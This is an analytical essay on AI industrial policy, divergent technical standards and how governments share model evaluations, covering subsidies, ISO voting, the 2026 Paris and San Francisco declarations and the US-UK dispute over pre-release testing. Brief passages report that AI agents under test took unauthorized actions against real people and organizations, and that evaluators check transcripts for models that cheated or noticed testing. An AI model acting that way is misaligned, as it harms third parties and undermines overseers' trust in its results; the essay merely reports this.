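*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Simon Evenett, Adam Jakubik, Fernando Martín and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund study, catalogued more than 2,500 industrial policy measures from 2023 to measure how governments respond to one another. Subsidies were the most common tool, and China, the EU and the United States together accounted for nearly half of the measures. When one of these three subsidized a product, the probability that another would do the same within a year was about 74%.

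That figure probably overstates how much the three economies react to one another's subsidies, so it is not proof of a subsidy race. They subsidize so many products that some of their measures would coincide by chance. Shared motives, such as easing a chip shortage or meeting a climate target, can also lead all three to subsidize the same thing in the same year independently. The study's regressions do find that a government is more likely to act in a sector where others acted before, but the researchers call these regressions exploratory. The study also counts measures without weighting them by size, so a small grant can "match" a huge one.

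Chip subsidies show how hard it is to tell which government is copying which. Congress authorized subsidies for chip factories at the start of 2021, the European Commission proposed a €43 billion plan in February 2022, and Congress funded the American subsidies in August 2022 with about $53 billion. Each side cited the other, as well as China and the pandemic shortages.

The record for AI is short and mixed. China's AI fund, Stargate and the EU's gigafactory fund all appeared in the first two months of 2025, which is consistent with a race. But Stargate's money was private, and the Chinese fund had clearly been in preparation before Stargate existed. US talks about a government stake in the labs have not yet prompted a European proposal to buy shares.

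### What a divided technology market would cost

Estimates of the cost of splitting the world into technology blocs vary widely with what economists assume. Diego Cerdeiro, Johannes Eugster, Rui Mano and colleagues (2021), in the IMF's *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, put the loss at around 5% of GDP for many economies. Shekhar Aiyar, Jiaqian Chen, Christian Ebeke and colleagues (2023), in the IMF's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, collected estimates for trade barriers alone that range from 0.2% of world output for a mild split to almost 7% for a severe one. With technological decoupling added, some countries could lose 8% to 12% of their output.

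Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, explain why poor countries might lose the most. In their model, companies learn from the foreign goods they buy, so a country that can no longer trade with technological leaders also improves more slowly. They project losses as high as 12% in some regions by 2040.

None of these figures measures a split in the market for AI models. The scenarios involve broad barriers to trade in goods, far beyond anything governments have done to chatbots. A European ministry's decision to use Mistral would cost a tiny fraction as much. Published papers and open weights could limit the harm from a split, because they let ideas cross borders even when companies cannot sell their services abroad. But if AI comes to do a large share of the world's research and office work, a country limited to models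 a year behind could lose more than it would from expensive imports, though nobody has good estimates of that loss yet.

These estimates also leave out a benefit of fragmentation, which is that a country with its own supplier can resist threats to cut off its access to models. Whether that is worth several per cent of GDP depends on how often such threats are made, which hardly anyone had reason to consider before June 2026.

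### Where the model fits AI badly

Brander and Spencer assume that the winner earns large profits, since otherwise governments would have nothing to compete for. The leading AI labs have large revenues but have spent more on training and computing than they earned, and cheap open-weight models limit what they can charge. A lab whose models are far ahead may one day win the prize of 100 in Krugman's example, but there may be no such prize if the labs keep catching up with one another within months.

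The result also depends on how firms compete. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly* (Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman, 1986) showed that if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy is usually a tax on exports, because the tax lets both firms charge more. AI labs compete in both ways, since they commit to computing capacity years ahead, which resembles choosing a quantity, and cut prices from month to month.

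The United States has at least three frontier labs and China has several, so a subsidy to OpenAI would take customers from Anthropic and Google before it took any from Mistral. It would also raise the price of inputs they all need, including researchers and chips. Dixit and Grossman argued in 1986 that if several advanced industries hire from the same limited pool of scientists, a subsidy to one pulls people out of the others. Because chips are scarce too, a good part of any AI subsidy would end up with Nvidia's shareholders. Some of any profit that a US subsidy helped the labs win would also go to their Gulf shareholders.

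Airliners stay in production for decades, so a company that decides against building one stays out of the market for a long time. An AI lab that falls behind can return with its next model, and competitors can learn from published research or by distillation. It is therefore hard for any subsidy to drive a rival out for good, and a late European entrant still has a chance to compete.

The model's biggest gap is its assumption that governments care only about profit, as a finance ministry might with airliners. The Europeans who reacted to the June order wanted to have working AI models in a crisis and to know about the flaws in their own systems. They also worried that Washington could cut off their access, which it can do without any subsidy or shareholding, so a government stake in one lab would only add to the reasons they already had for building their own.

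## Whether technical standards and safety rules would diverge

Customers could one day switch from an American lab to a European one without much trouble if both tested, labelled and documented their models in the same way. If governments wrote conflicting rules, each lab would have to adapt its product for every market or stay out of some, and customers would have fewer suppliers even where no government had banned a company.

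### How a standard becomes a condition of sale

A technical standard is a written specification that lets different companies' products work together or lets buyers judge them by the same criteria. The Wi-Fi standard lets laptops and routers from different makers connect. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organization should manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses, and auditors can certify companies against it. Engineers draft standards in committees, and most of these engineers work for companies with an interest in the result.

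| Body | Who votes | What it takes to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO and IEC, whose joint committee writes worldwide AI standards | National standards bodies, one vote each | Two-thirds of the committee's active members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards | National standards bodies | A majority that takes population into account |
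| 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards | Companies and other member organizations, one vote each | Usually consensus, otherwise 71% |
| IETF, which writes internet standards | Nobody formally | The chair judges whether there is "rough consensus" |

A private institute casts the American vote at ISO, and a government agency casts China's. In both countries, companies staff the national committees that prepare the vote, so a champion can shape its country's position, but it cannot pass a standard alone. If the US government owned part of OpenAI, the United States would still have only one vote.

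Standards are voluntary until a law or a large buyer requires them. China marks some of its national standards as mandatory and others as recommended, but regulators often make a recommended standard a condition of a licence. In the EU, a law such as the AI Act sets broad requirements, and the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical detail. Once the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but few want the expense and uncertainty.

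The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. It allows exceptions, including for national security, and like the WTO's subsidy rules it covers only goods. A government that wrote unusual rules for chatbots would therefore face little challenge under it.

State backing could lead to divergent rules in three ways. The government could write rules around its champion's products, other governments could reject rules it had shaped, or sanctions could keep the champion's engineers from working with engineers elsewhere.

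### Writing the rules around a home product

China's third-generation (3G) mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, is a well-known case of a government promoting its own technology. Datang, a state-owned equipment maker, developed it with the German company Siemens, and the UN's telecoms agency accepted it in May 2000 as one of several 3G standards. Europeans had been using 3G since 2003, but China issued no 3G licences until January 2009, largely because TD-SCDMA was not ready. The government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the largest operator, and let two smaller operators use foreign standards. China Mobile had roughly 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, but it could not offer them an iPhone until January 2014. No large foreign operator adopted TD-SCDMA.

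For 4G, Chinese companies instead got their preferred technology included in the worldwide LTE standard as a variant, which operators in India, Japan and the United States also used. The Chinese state backed its companies in both generations, so state backing alone does not explain why the earlier standard stayed in China and the 4G variant spread abroad.

China went further with WAPI, its security standard for wireless networks. In 2003 it announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI by June 2004 at the latest. Foreign makers could get the secret encryption method only by working with government-approved Chinese companies, some of them competitors. Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. In March 2004 three US cabinet members wrote to Beijing in protest, and in April China suspended the requirement indefinitely. It then proposed WAPI as an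 international standard, but in 2006 national standards bodies voted it down and adopted the American-backed alternative. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved Wi-Fi phones only if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China had no Wi-Fi, and a model with both systems followed in 2010.

National industrial policy can split a technical standard even between countries with no security rivalry. In the 1960s the French government promoted SECAM, a French system for colour television, while West Germany and most of Western Europe chose PAL, from the German company Telefunken. Conferences in Vienna and Oslo failed to settle on one system, and Europe used both until digital television replaced them. France and West Germany belonged to the same alliance and common market.

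A US government with shares in the labs would have a similar motive, and it has already given its AI testing body, CAISI, a promotional role. The Commerce Department set up CAISI in June 2025 and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI also develops voluntary standards. Shares in OpenAI would give Washington a financial interest in addition to the commercial one it already pursues.

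### Refusing a standard that another government shaped

American allies have rejected a standard because they distrusted the US agency behind it. In 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, published two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, and the United States later proposed them to ISO. Delegates from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries suspected that the NSA knew how to break the methods. They had reason to worry, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden had suggested that the agency planted a weakness in an earlier random-number standard. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, and in 2018 ISO's encryption experts dropped the proposal.

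ISO delegates objected to the NSA's motives and secrecy when it proposed the Simon and Speck ciphers, even though the agency owned no shares in a company that would have profited from them. They would probably examine a test for AI models just as closely if the government that wrote it also owned part of the labs whose models it tested. Altman's idea that the government hold an equal share in every leading American lab would remove Washington's reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but not its reason to favour both over France's Mistral.

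Still, ISO kept a single list of standard encryption methods when it rejected the NSA's two ciphers. Mobile networks also kept a common standard. In 2016 3GPP chose an error-correction method championed by Huawei for one part of the 5G signal and a method favoured by Western companies for another. Australia and Sweden later banned Huawei's equipment but built their networks to the same 5G standard, including the part Huawei had championed. Governments can shut out a company and still use a standard it helped to write, as long as they can read the specification and buy the equipment from someone else.

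Europe has also reduced foreign influence over its own standards. Companies, including Huawei and large American firms, vote at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. An EU law adopted in December 2022 requires that only national standards bodies decide on ETSI's work for the Commission. For AI standards, the Commission turned to CEN and CENELEC instead of ETSI. The law applies to both private and state-owned companies, and the EU was reacting to foreign influence in general.

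### Huawei and the empty chairs

On May 16, 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which barred anyone from sending the company controlled American technology without a licence. Standards meetings consist largely of engineers explaining technology to one another, so lawyers told many American engineers to say little, or to stay away, when Huawei was present. The IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standard, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days. A temporary licence allowed work on 5G standards to continue until the department dropped that permission in August.

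Putting Huawei on the US Entity List was meant to weaken the company, but it also discouraged its American competitors from contributing to standards committees. In April 2020, senators complained that the United States was losing influence over 5G. That June, the Commerce Department issued a rule letting American companies share lightly controlled technology with Huawei without a licence when developing standards in recognized bodies. In September 2022, it extended the rule to software and to every company on the list.

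It is hard to measure what the United States lost in those thirteen months. 3GPP publishes its documents, and US export rules do not cover published information, so American companies kept taking part in its meetings. No rival 5G standard emerged. The harm was probably greatest in smaller bodies that kept their drafts private.

The 2022 rule matters for AI because the Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. Without the rule, American engineers might have had to leave the room when either organization's staff joined a discussion of AI testing. The department listed Zhipu for helping to modernize China's military and did not cite the company's state investors.

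### What a lab had to build for in late 2026

AI rules in the EU, the United States and China differ in a few ways that affect the product itself.

| Matter | European Union | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | The developer assesses its own model. Above a set amount of training computation it must also notify the Commission and keep a safety framework | No federal law requires approval, although the administration reviews some models. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework | The developer must pass a security assessment and register the service before offering it to the public |
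| Content of answers | The AI Act does not prescribe a political line | Federal agencies must buy models that meet a 2025 order's tests of truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Answers must uphold "core socialist values" |
| Marks on AI-generated media | A mark that machines can detect | California requires hidden marks and a free detection tool from large providers | Visible labels and hidden data in the file |
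| Training data | A public summary and a copyright policy | California requires a public summary | Checks on each source, and rejection of sources with more than 5% illegal or harmful material |

China's rules are the most specific about the model's behaviour. A 2024 technical document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a lab cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

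A lab can meet most of these rules by changing the filters, labels and paperwork around a single model, so divergence costs less for AI than it did for mobile phones, which needed different radio chips. China's registration requirement is much harder to meet. The same 2024 document tells companies that build a public service on another firm's model to use a registered one, which rules out the leading American models. Apple therefore chose Alibaba as a partner for the AI features of iPhones sold in China.

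Europe is also diverging from the international standard, for reasons unrelated to state ownership. European officials judged that ISO/IEC 42001 would not satisfy the AI Act, because the standard helps an organization manage its own risks, while the act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing a separate quality standard. They missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for a full set of AI standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until as late as December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted with comments from the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. None of the American companies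 had its government as a shareholder, so they differed because of their own judgment of the rules.

### Rival institutions in the summer of 2026

The meetings of mid-2026 suggested that Washington and Beijing were also building separate institutions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings briefing for a July dialogue, describes them as evidence of a growing split. In late June the United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its group on AI supply chains, and 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Three weeks later, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

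Premier Li Qiang had proposed the Shanghai organization in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn as a way to set rules and make AI a "public good," speaking at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, which Trump skipped after meeting him (Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025)). Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela are among its 29 founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia and countries in Africa and Asia, but India is not, according to Washington Examiner's *China's AI strength is growing as America stunts our own*. The United States is not a member either.

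Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI rules would lack traction without impressive Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before WAICO's launch. On this view, a successful champion helps its government shape rules because other countries want to use its model. Moonshot was privately founded, and a wholly privately owned American lab would have much the same effect.

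It is less clear that the new World AI Cooperation Organization will write its own standards. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, published conflicting views of its purpose in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*. One contributor sees it as an alternative to rights-based rules and calls Serbia's membership a warning to Europe. Another points out that standards are only one of its pillars and that Chinese officials talk more about development and access to AI. ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard, so an organization that started in July has had little time to produce one. Chinese delegates also still vote alongside Americans and Europeans in ISO's AI committee.

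Washington and Beijing also kept some contact. Xi and Trump agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026)), although few details had emerged a month later (The Next Web, 2026). On September 2, G20 innovation ministers, including China's representatives, agreed a statement on emerging technologies. Washington Examiner's opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as Trump's answer to the Shanghai organization, which is a strange description given that China endorsed it.

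### The September call and the Paris Declaration

Two groups of governments asked for common safety rules in September and November. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and assessment by independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and it asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach agreed levels of capability.

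Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the call. It stayed open to more signatories, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. None of these countries is home to a leading American or Chinese lab, so the signatories were asking other countries' companies to accept the tests.

Governments and companies, including some AI labs, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9, and the Government of the Netherlands published it the next day. The declaration commits the signers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods. Developers also promise to disclose what their models can do and to keep a way of shutting them down.

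The text requires companies to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country can keep its own standard. A country can also recognize a foreign standard, which would let a lab run one set of tests for several markets, but the text does not oblige it to.

| Agreement | Governments that signed | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September call | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
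| Paris Declaration | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, Britain | The United States, China, Germany, the European Commission |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 15) | The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates | China, France, Canada |

Nine companies signed in Paris: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Nichols (2026) doubts how much the commitments can achieve without Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments.

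France's public investment bank owns shares in Mistral, and Canada plans to invest up to 1.6 billion dollars in Cohere, yet both companies and both governments signed up to common standards. State backing may even have encouraged these countries to seek common rules, since a smaller lab gains more from being able to sell in many countries after one set of tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed a declaration that the US government did not. A government stake might make it harder for companies to sign such agreements independently. Even without voting rights, Washington could expect a company it partly owned to follow its position abroad, and if the company did, other countries might take its signature less seriously.

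### An accord to protect supply chains from China

The San Francisco Declaration came six days after Paris. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported nine signatories. The State Department's list also included Singapore, making ten, according to iFeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards.

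The signers agreed to rely less on single suppliers and to protect AI technology that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally transferred. They defined sensitive technology broadly to include software and know-how, and critical infrastructure to include ports, energy systems and digital platforms. Five working groups will continue this work. The accord does not create a common list of controlled technologies or set binding limits on exports to China.

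Beijing objected at once. Its foreign ministry said on November 16 that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI, and the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Some EU members also worried, chiefly that Washington's broad language could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. France had already been among the sharpest critics of Pax Silica. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times, cites Euronews as reporting that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

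The accord lists "non-market policies and practices", diplomatic language for state support like China's, among the problems that the signers will tackle together. State backing is therefore one stated reason for the accord, along with theft, economic coercion and military risk. The signers object to Chinese state support, not to state ownership in general. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed, though their governments own AI companies or hold shares in foreign labs, and the US government owns nearly a tenth of Intel. It is hard to tell how much of the objection would remain if China were not a rival.

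The accord should bring the signers' markets closer together for trade. Governments that trust one another's ports, chip plants and data centres have less reason to restrict purchases from one another, and the working groups give them a place to settle disputes. The accord also pushes the signers' markets further from China's, mainly in minerals, chips and equipment. It contains little about how a lab should test or release a model, so it does not yet unite or divide markets on safety rules.

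The membership lists also overlap too much to form two separate blocs. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco Declaration, and Japan and Britain signed both the Paris and the San Francisco texts. The other five San Francisco signers, including the United States, are on neither published safety list. India did not join China's organization and signed neither safety text.

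The working group on technology security could change this. If it produced a shared list of sensitive AI technology that included test methods or findings about dangerous abilities, Britain and Japan would have promised in Paris to publish comparable results and in San Francisco to guard some of them. The two promises are compatible because the Paris text covers only "non-sensitive" findings, but the governments that decide what counts as sensitive would then also decide how much safety knowledge is shared internationally. A US government with a financial stake in the labs would have one more reason to define the word broadly.

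## Sharing model evaluations between governments

The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised to share only "non-sensitive" findings about AI models, but government testers' most useful findings are often sensitive. Institutes evaluate a model by scoring it on tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or planning a laboratory experiment. Testers often switch off some of the developer's safeguards to see what the model could do for someone who had got around them.

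Cooperation between governments on this work involves four things, all of which could also help a rival lab or an attacker.

| What cooperation involves | Who normally supplies it | What a rival or an attacker could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to a model before release | The lab | Use its hacking or biology skills without safeguards, or copy its abilities by distillation |
| Test methods, meaning questions, software and scoring rules | The institutes | Train a model on the questions so that it scores well, or learn from the dangerous material in some of them |
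| Results | The institutes and the lab | See how far ahead a lab is and which model is worth stealing |
| Flaws, such as a working jailbreak | Whoever finds them | Exploit them until the lab fixes them |

Methods are the easiest to share. Britain's AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and released more of its research tools in June 2026. Test questions need more care. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), suggests matching the level of detail to the reader. The public would get enough to understand a result, the developer would get a full account of each flaw, and trusted governments would get sensitive details under suitable controls.

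Evaluation results are hard to interpret without knowing the methods behind them. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a new set of similar questions it would probably score between 74 and 89, so British testers could report 83 and American testers 87 without either having made a mistake. To compare the two scores, officials would also need to know which version of the model each side tested, with what prompts and how many attempts.

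Security flaws are the most urgent findings to pass on, but they are also the most dangerous to publish. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI, the American institute, had found two security holes in its ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. That month Anthropic said it had given government researchers versions of its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences because of what they found (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

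Only the lab can grant access to its model. Testers normally use the model over a connection to the lab's computers, and the weights stay there. Britain has voluntary agreements with American companies, but no agreement that obliges the US government to supply American models. A US government that can influence those companies can therefore also decide what British testers see.

### The network of safety institutes

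Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China did not join. For their first joint test, the members chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, which they could run without anyone's permission. The network described the exercise as a proof of concept meant to explore methods, not to produce new safety findings. The main lesson was that seemingly minor differences in how testers set up the same test could change a model's score.

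Two more joint tests followed in 2025. In one, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and that people still had to check the work of the AI models that graded the answers. In the other, they tested AI agents for leaks of private information, fraud and hacking. The United States took part in neither test.

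The network as a whole has therefore practised on models anyone could download. Britain and the United States went further on their own. They signed a memorandum in April 2024, and at the end of that year AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried.

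The British institute then replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American institute dropped "safety" in June when it became CAISI. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the British change as alignment with American priorities. In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, with Britain as its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). All ten members stayed. The new name fits their earlier work, which had mostly been on how to measure models.

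In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Much of the advice is about avoiding misleading scores. It recommends that evaluators split the questions into a handful for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts, and 20 to 30% that they leave untouched until the final run. It also recommends that they record whether safeguards were on, compare the automatic grader with human judges on a sample, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed it was being tested.

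The members left out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. These tests reveal the most about danger, and governments would also find them the hardest to discuss openly. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

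The guidance builds mainly on a document from the US standards agency, NIST, which houses CAISI. It was completed only weeks after Washington had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, so the June order did not stop allies from adopting American test methods. Testers have less reason to distrust a published test method than ISO's delegates had to distrust the NSA's ciphers, because they can rerun the test themselves. In 2026, CAISI and AISI also published a joint paper on analysing test logs. Of the four things in the table, methods seem the least likely to suffer from distrust between governments.

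### The British dispute

In early August 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI tested almost every frontier model from Western companies before release and that only the United States had comparable access. He added that Britain would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped being enough.

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations but not to the UK AI Security Institute. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Anthropic gave no public reason. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "co-ordinating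 with the US government" to add domestic and international partners quickly.

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates the defence of American computer systems, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official told Politico the reason was that the labs are "American companies" and that Washington had treated every earlier frontier model the same way. The official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

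The timing mattered because both companies had just released new models. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Although the request came with no published legal order, neither company seems to have resisted it. After the June episode, both knew that the government had stronger tools.

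Britain's public response was restrained. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the Cabinet Office had said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was still working with Anthropic. Meanwhile, Narayan lobbied American officials in private, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the Telegraph and the Guardian.

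On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration would again let American labs give AISI early access. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). It is unclear whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1. The disagreement over regulation continued, and Narayan was due to argue in a speech the next day that the labs could not be left to regulate themselves.

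### Why Washington asked

The US government owned no part of either company, so a shareholding cannot explain the request. Anthropic, the company that certainly withheld a model, had reportedly not discussed a government stake.

Washington could still have had a less direct commercial motive, such as protecting American labs from embarrassment. In the summer, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents under test at AISI had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Most of those actions involved Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations, which may help explain why it held back the next version from AISI. But that would be Anthropic's reason, and it does not explain why the White House also approached OpenAI.

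Concern for American systems is a better explanation. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives a head start to whoever has it, and each additional user makes a leak more likely. The same White House office had acted similarly in June, when it and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). That request excluded nearly everyone, including most Americans, so the office was not singling out Britain.

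But the security explanation fits some models better than others. Although OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra in its "critical" category for hacking ability, AISI had tested it before its release on September 3, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The British institute had also tested Mythos 5 when Anthropic otherwise offered it mainly to American organizations. Opus 5.5 and the two new GPT-6 models were on general sale by the time the request became public, so withholding them from AISI could have protected American systems for a few weeks at most. A British tester is also not the most likely route for a leak. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the labs themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

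The remaining explanation is national preference, the belief that American officials should get access to American products first, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. The official's first words to Politico, about "American companies", support this explanation, as does President Trump's remark, reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. The testing of Astra is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy applied to every frontier model, unless the American agencies had finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to test it next.

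A security office probably wanted to go first and thought it obvious that Americans should. Either motive could have produced the request even if the government had held no shares in the lab. The lab's own government interrupted the sharing and the foreign government pressed for more of it, which is the opposite of the claim that state backing makes foreign governments share less.

Britain's treatment is discouraging for other countries. The request came even though Britain shares intelligence with the United States, had arguably the world's strongest testing institute, and had aligned its AI policy with Washington's. But its minister got the decision reversed 17 days after it became public, which suggests that no powerful group in Washington had a strong interest in it. Kenya or France might have waited longer. Britain regained a permission that a future official could withdraw just as easily.

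### When the owner also runs the tests

A US stake in a lab would add a financial motive to this arrangement. The Commerce Department already holds the government's Intel shares and runs CAISI. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted a kind of sovereign wealth fund for AI shares. Commerce could end up owning part of OpenAI while deciding what to publish about flaws in the company's models.

Suppose news of a serious flaw delayed a release and cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 2%, or about $17 billion. The government's 5% stake would lose about $850 million. That loss, around $2.50 for each American, would be trivial for the Treasury, but it would matter more to the officials in charge of the fund and to politicians who had promised every household a dividend from it. Even if no one ordered a cover-up, testers might learn that some findings caused trouble with their superiors, and choose easier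 tests or softer wording.

Evidence from environmental regulation suggests that governments go easier on what they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. The comparison with an AI lab is loose, because public bodies owned those facilities outright and a passive 5% stake gives a government much less reason for favouritism.

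Foreign testers might discount American findings even if CAISI stayed honest. Suppose that one new model in five has a serious flaw, and that an honest institute finds and reports nine in ten of them. After a clean report, the chance that the model still has a serious flaw is about 2%. If British officials suspected CAISI of hiding half of the flaws it found, they would put that chance at about 12%. They would have to repeat the tests themselves, which takes time and requires access to the model. But they could place more trust than before in an American report that did announce a flaw, since the government would have published it against its own interest.

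The main reply is that the dangers are shared. A model that helps someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen threatens its owner's country too, and the United States has more computers to attack than any other country. The White House put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, a destructive piece of Russian malware released in 2017, at over $10 billion. If a flaw added nine percentage points to the chance of an attack costing the United States $10 billion, the expected loss would rise by $900 million, more than the $850 million that the government stood to lose on its shares. A shareholder also has a reason to want flaws found early, because a disaster after release would hurt the company far more than a delay would.

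This is a good reason to expect an owner to test carefully and insist on repairs, but a weaker reason to expect it to tell other governments about flaws. CAISI could report a flaw privately to OpenAI, which could fix it without anyone else finding out. Foreign users would benefit too, since OpenAI runs its models on its own servers. But many jailbreaks work on several labs' models, and a government that owned part of OpenAI would have less reason to warn Mistral about one. Foreign officials would also not learn about the flaws that no one had managed to fix, which they would most need to know about.

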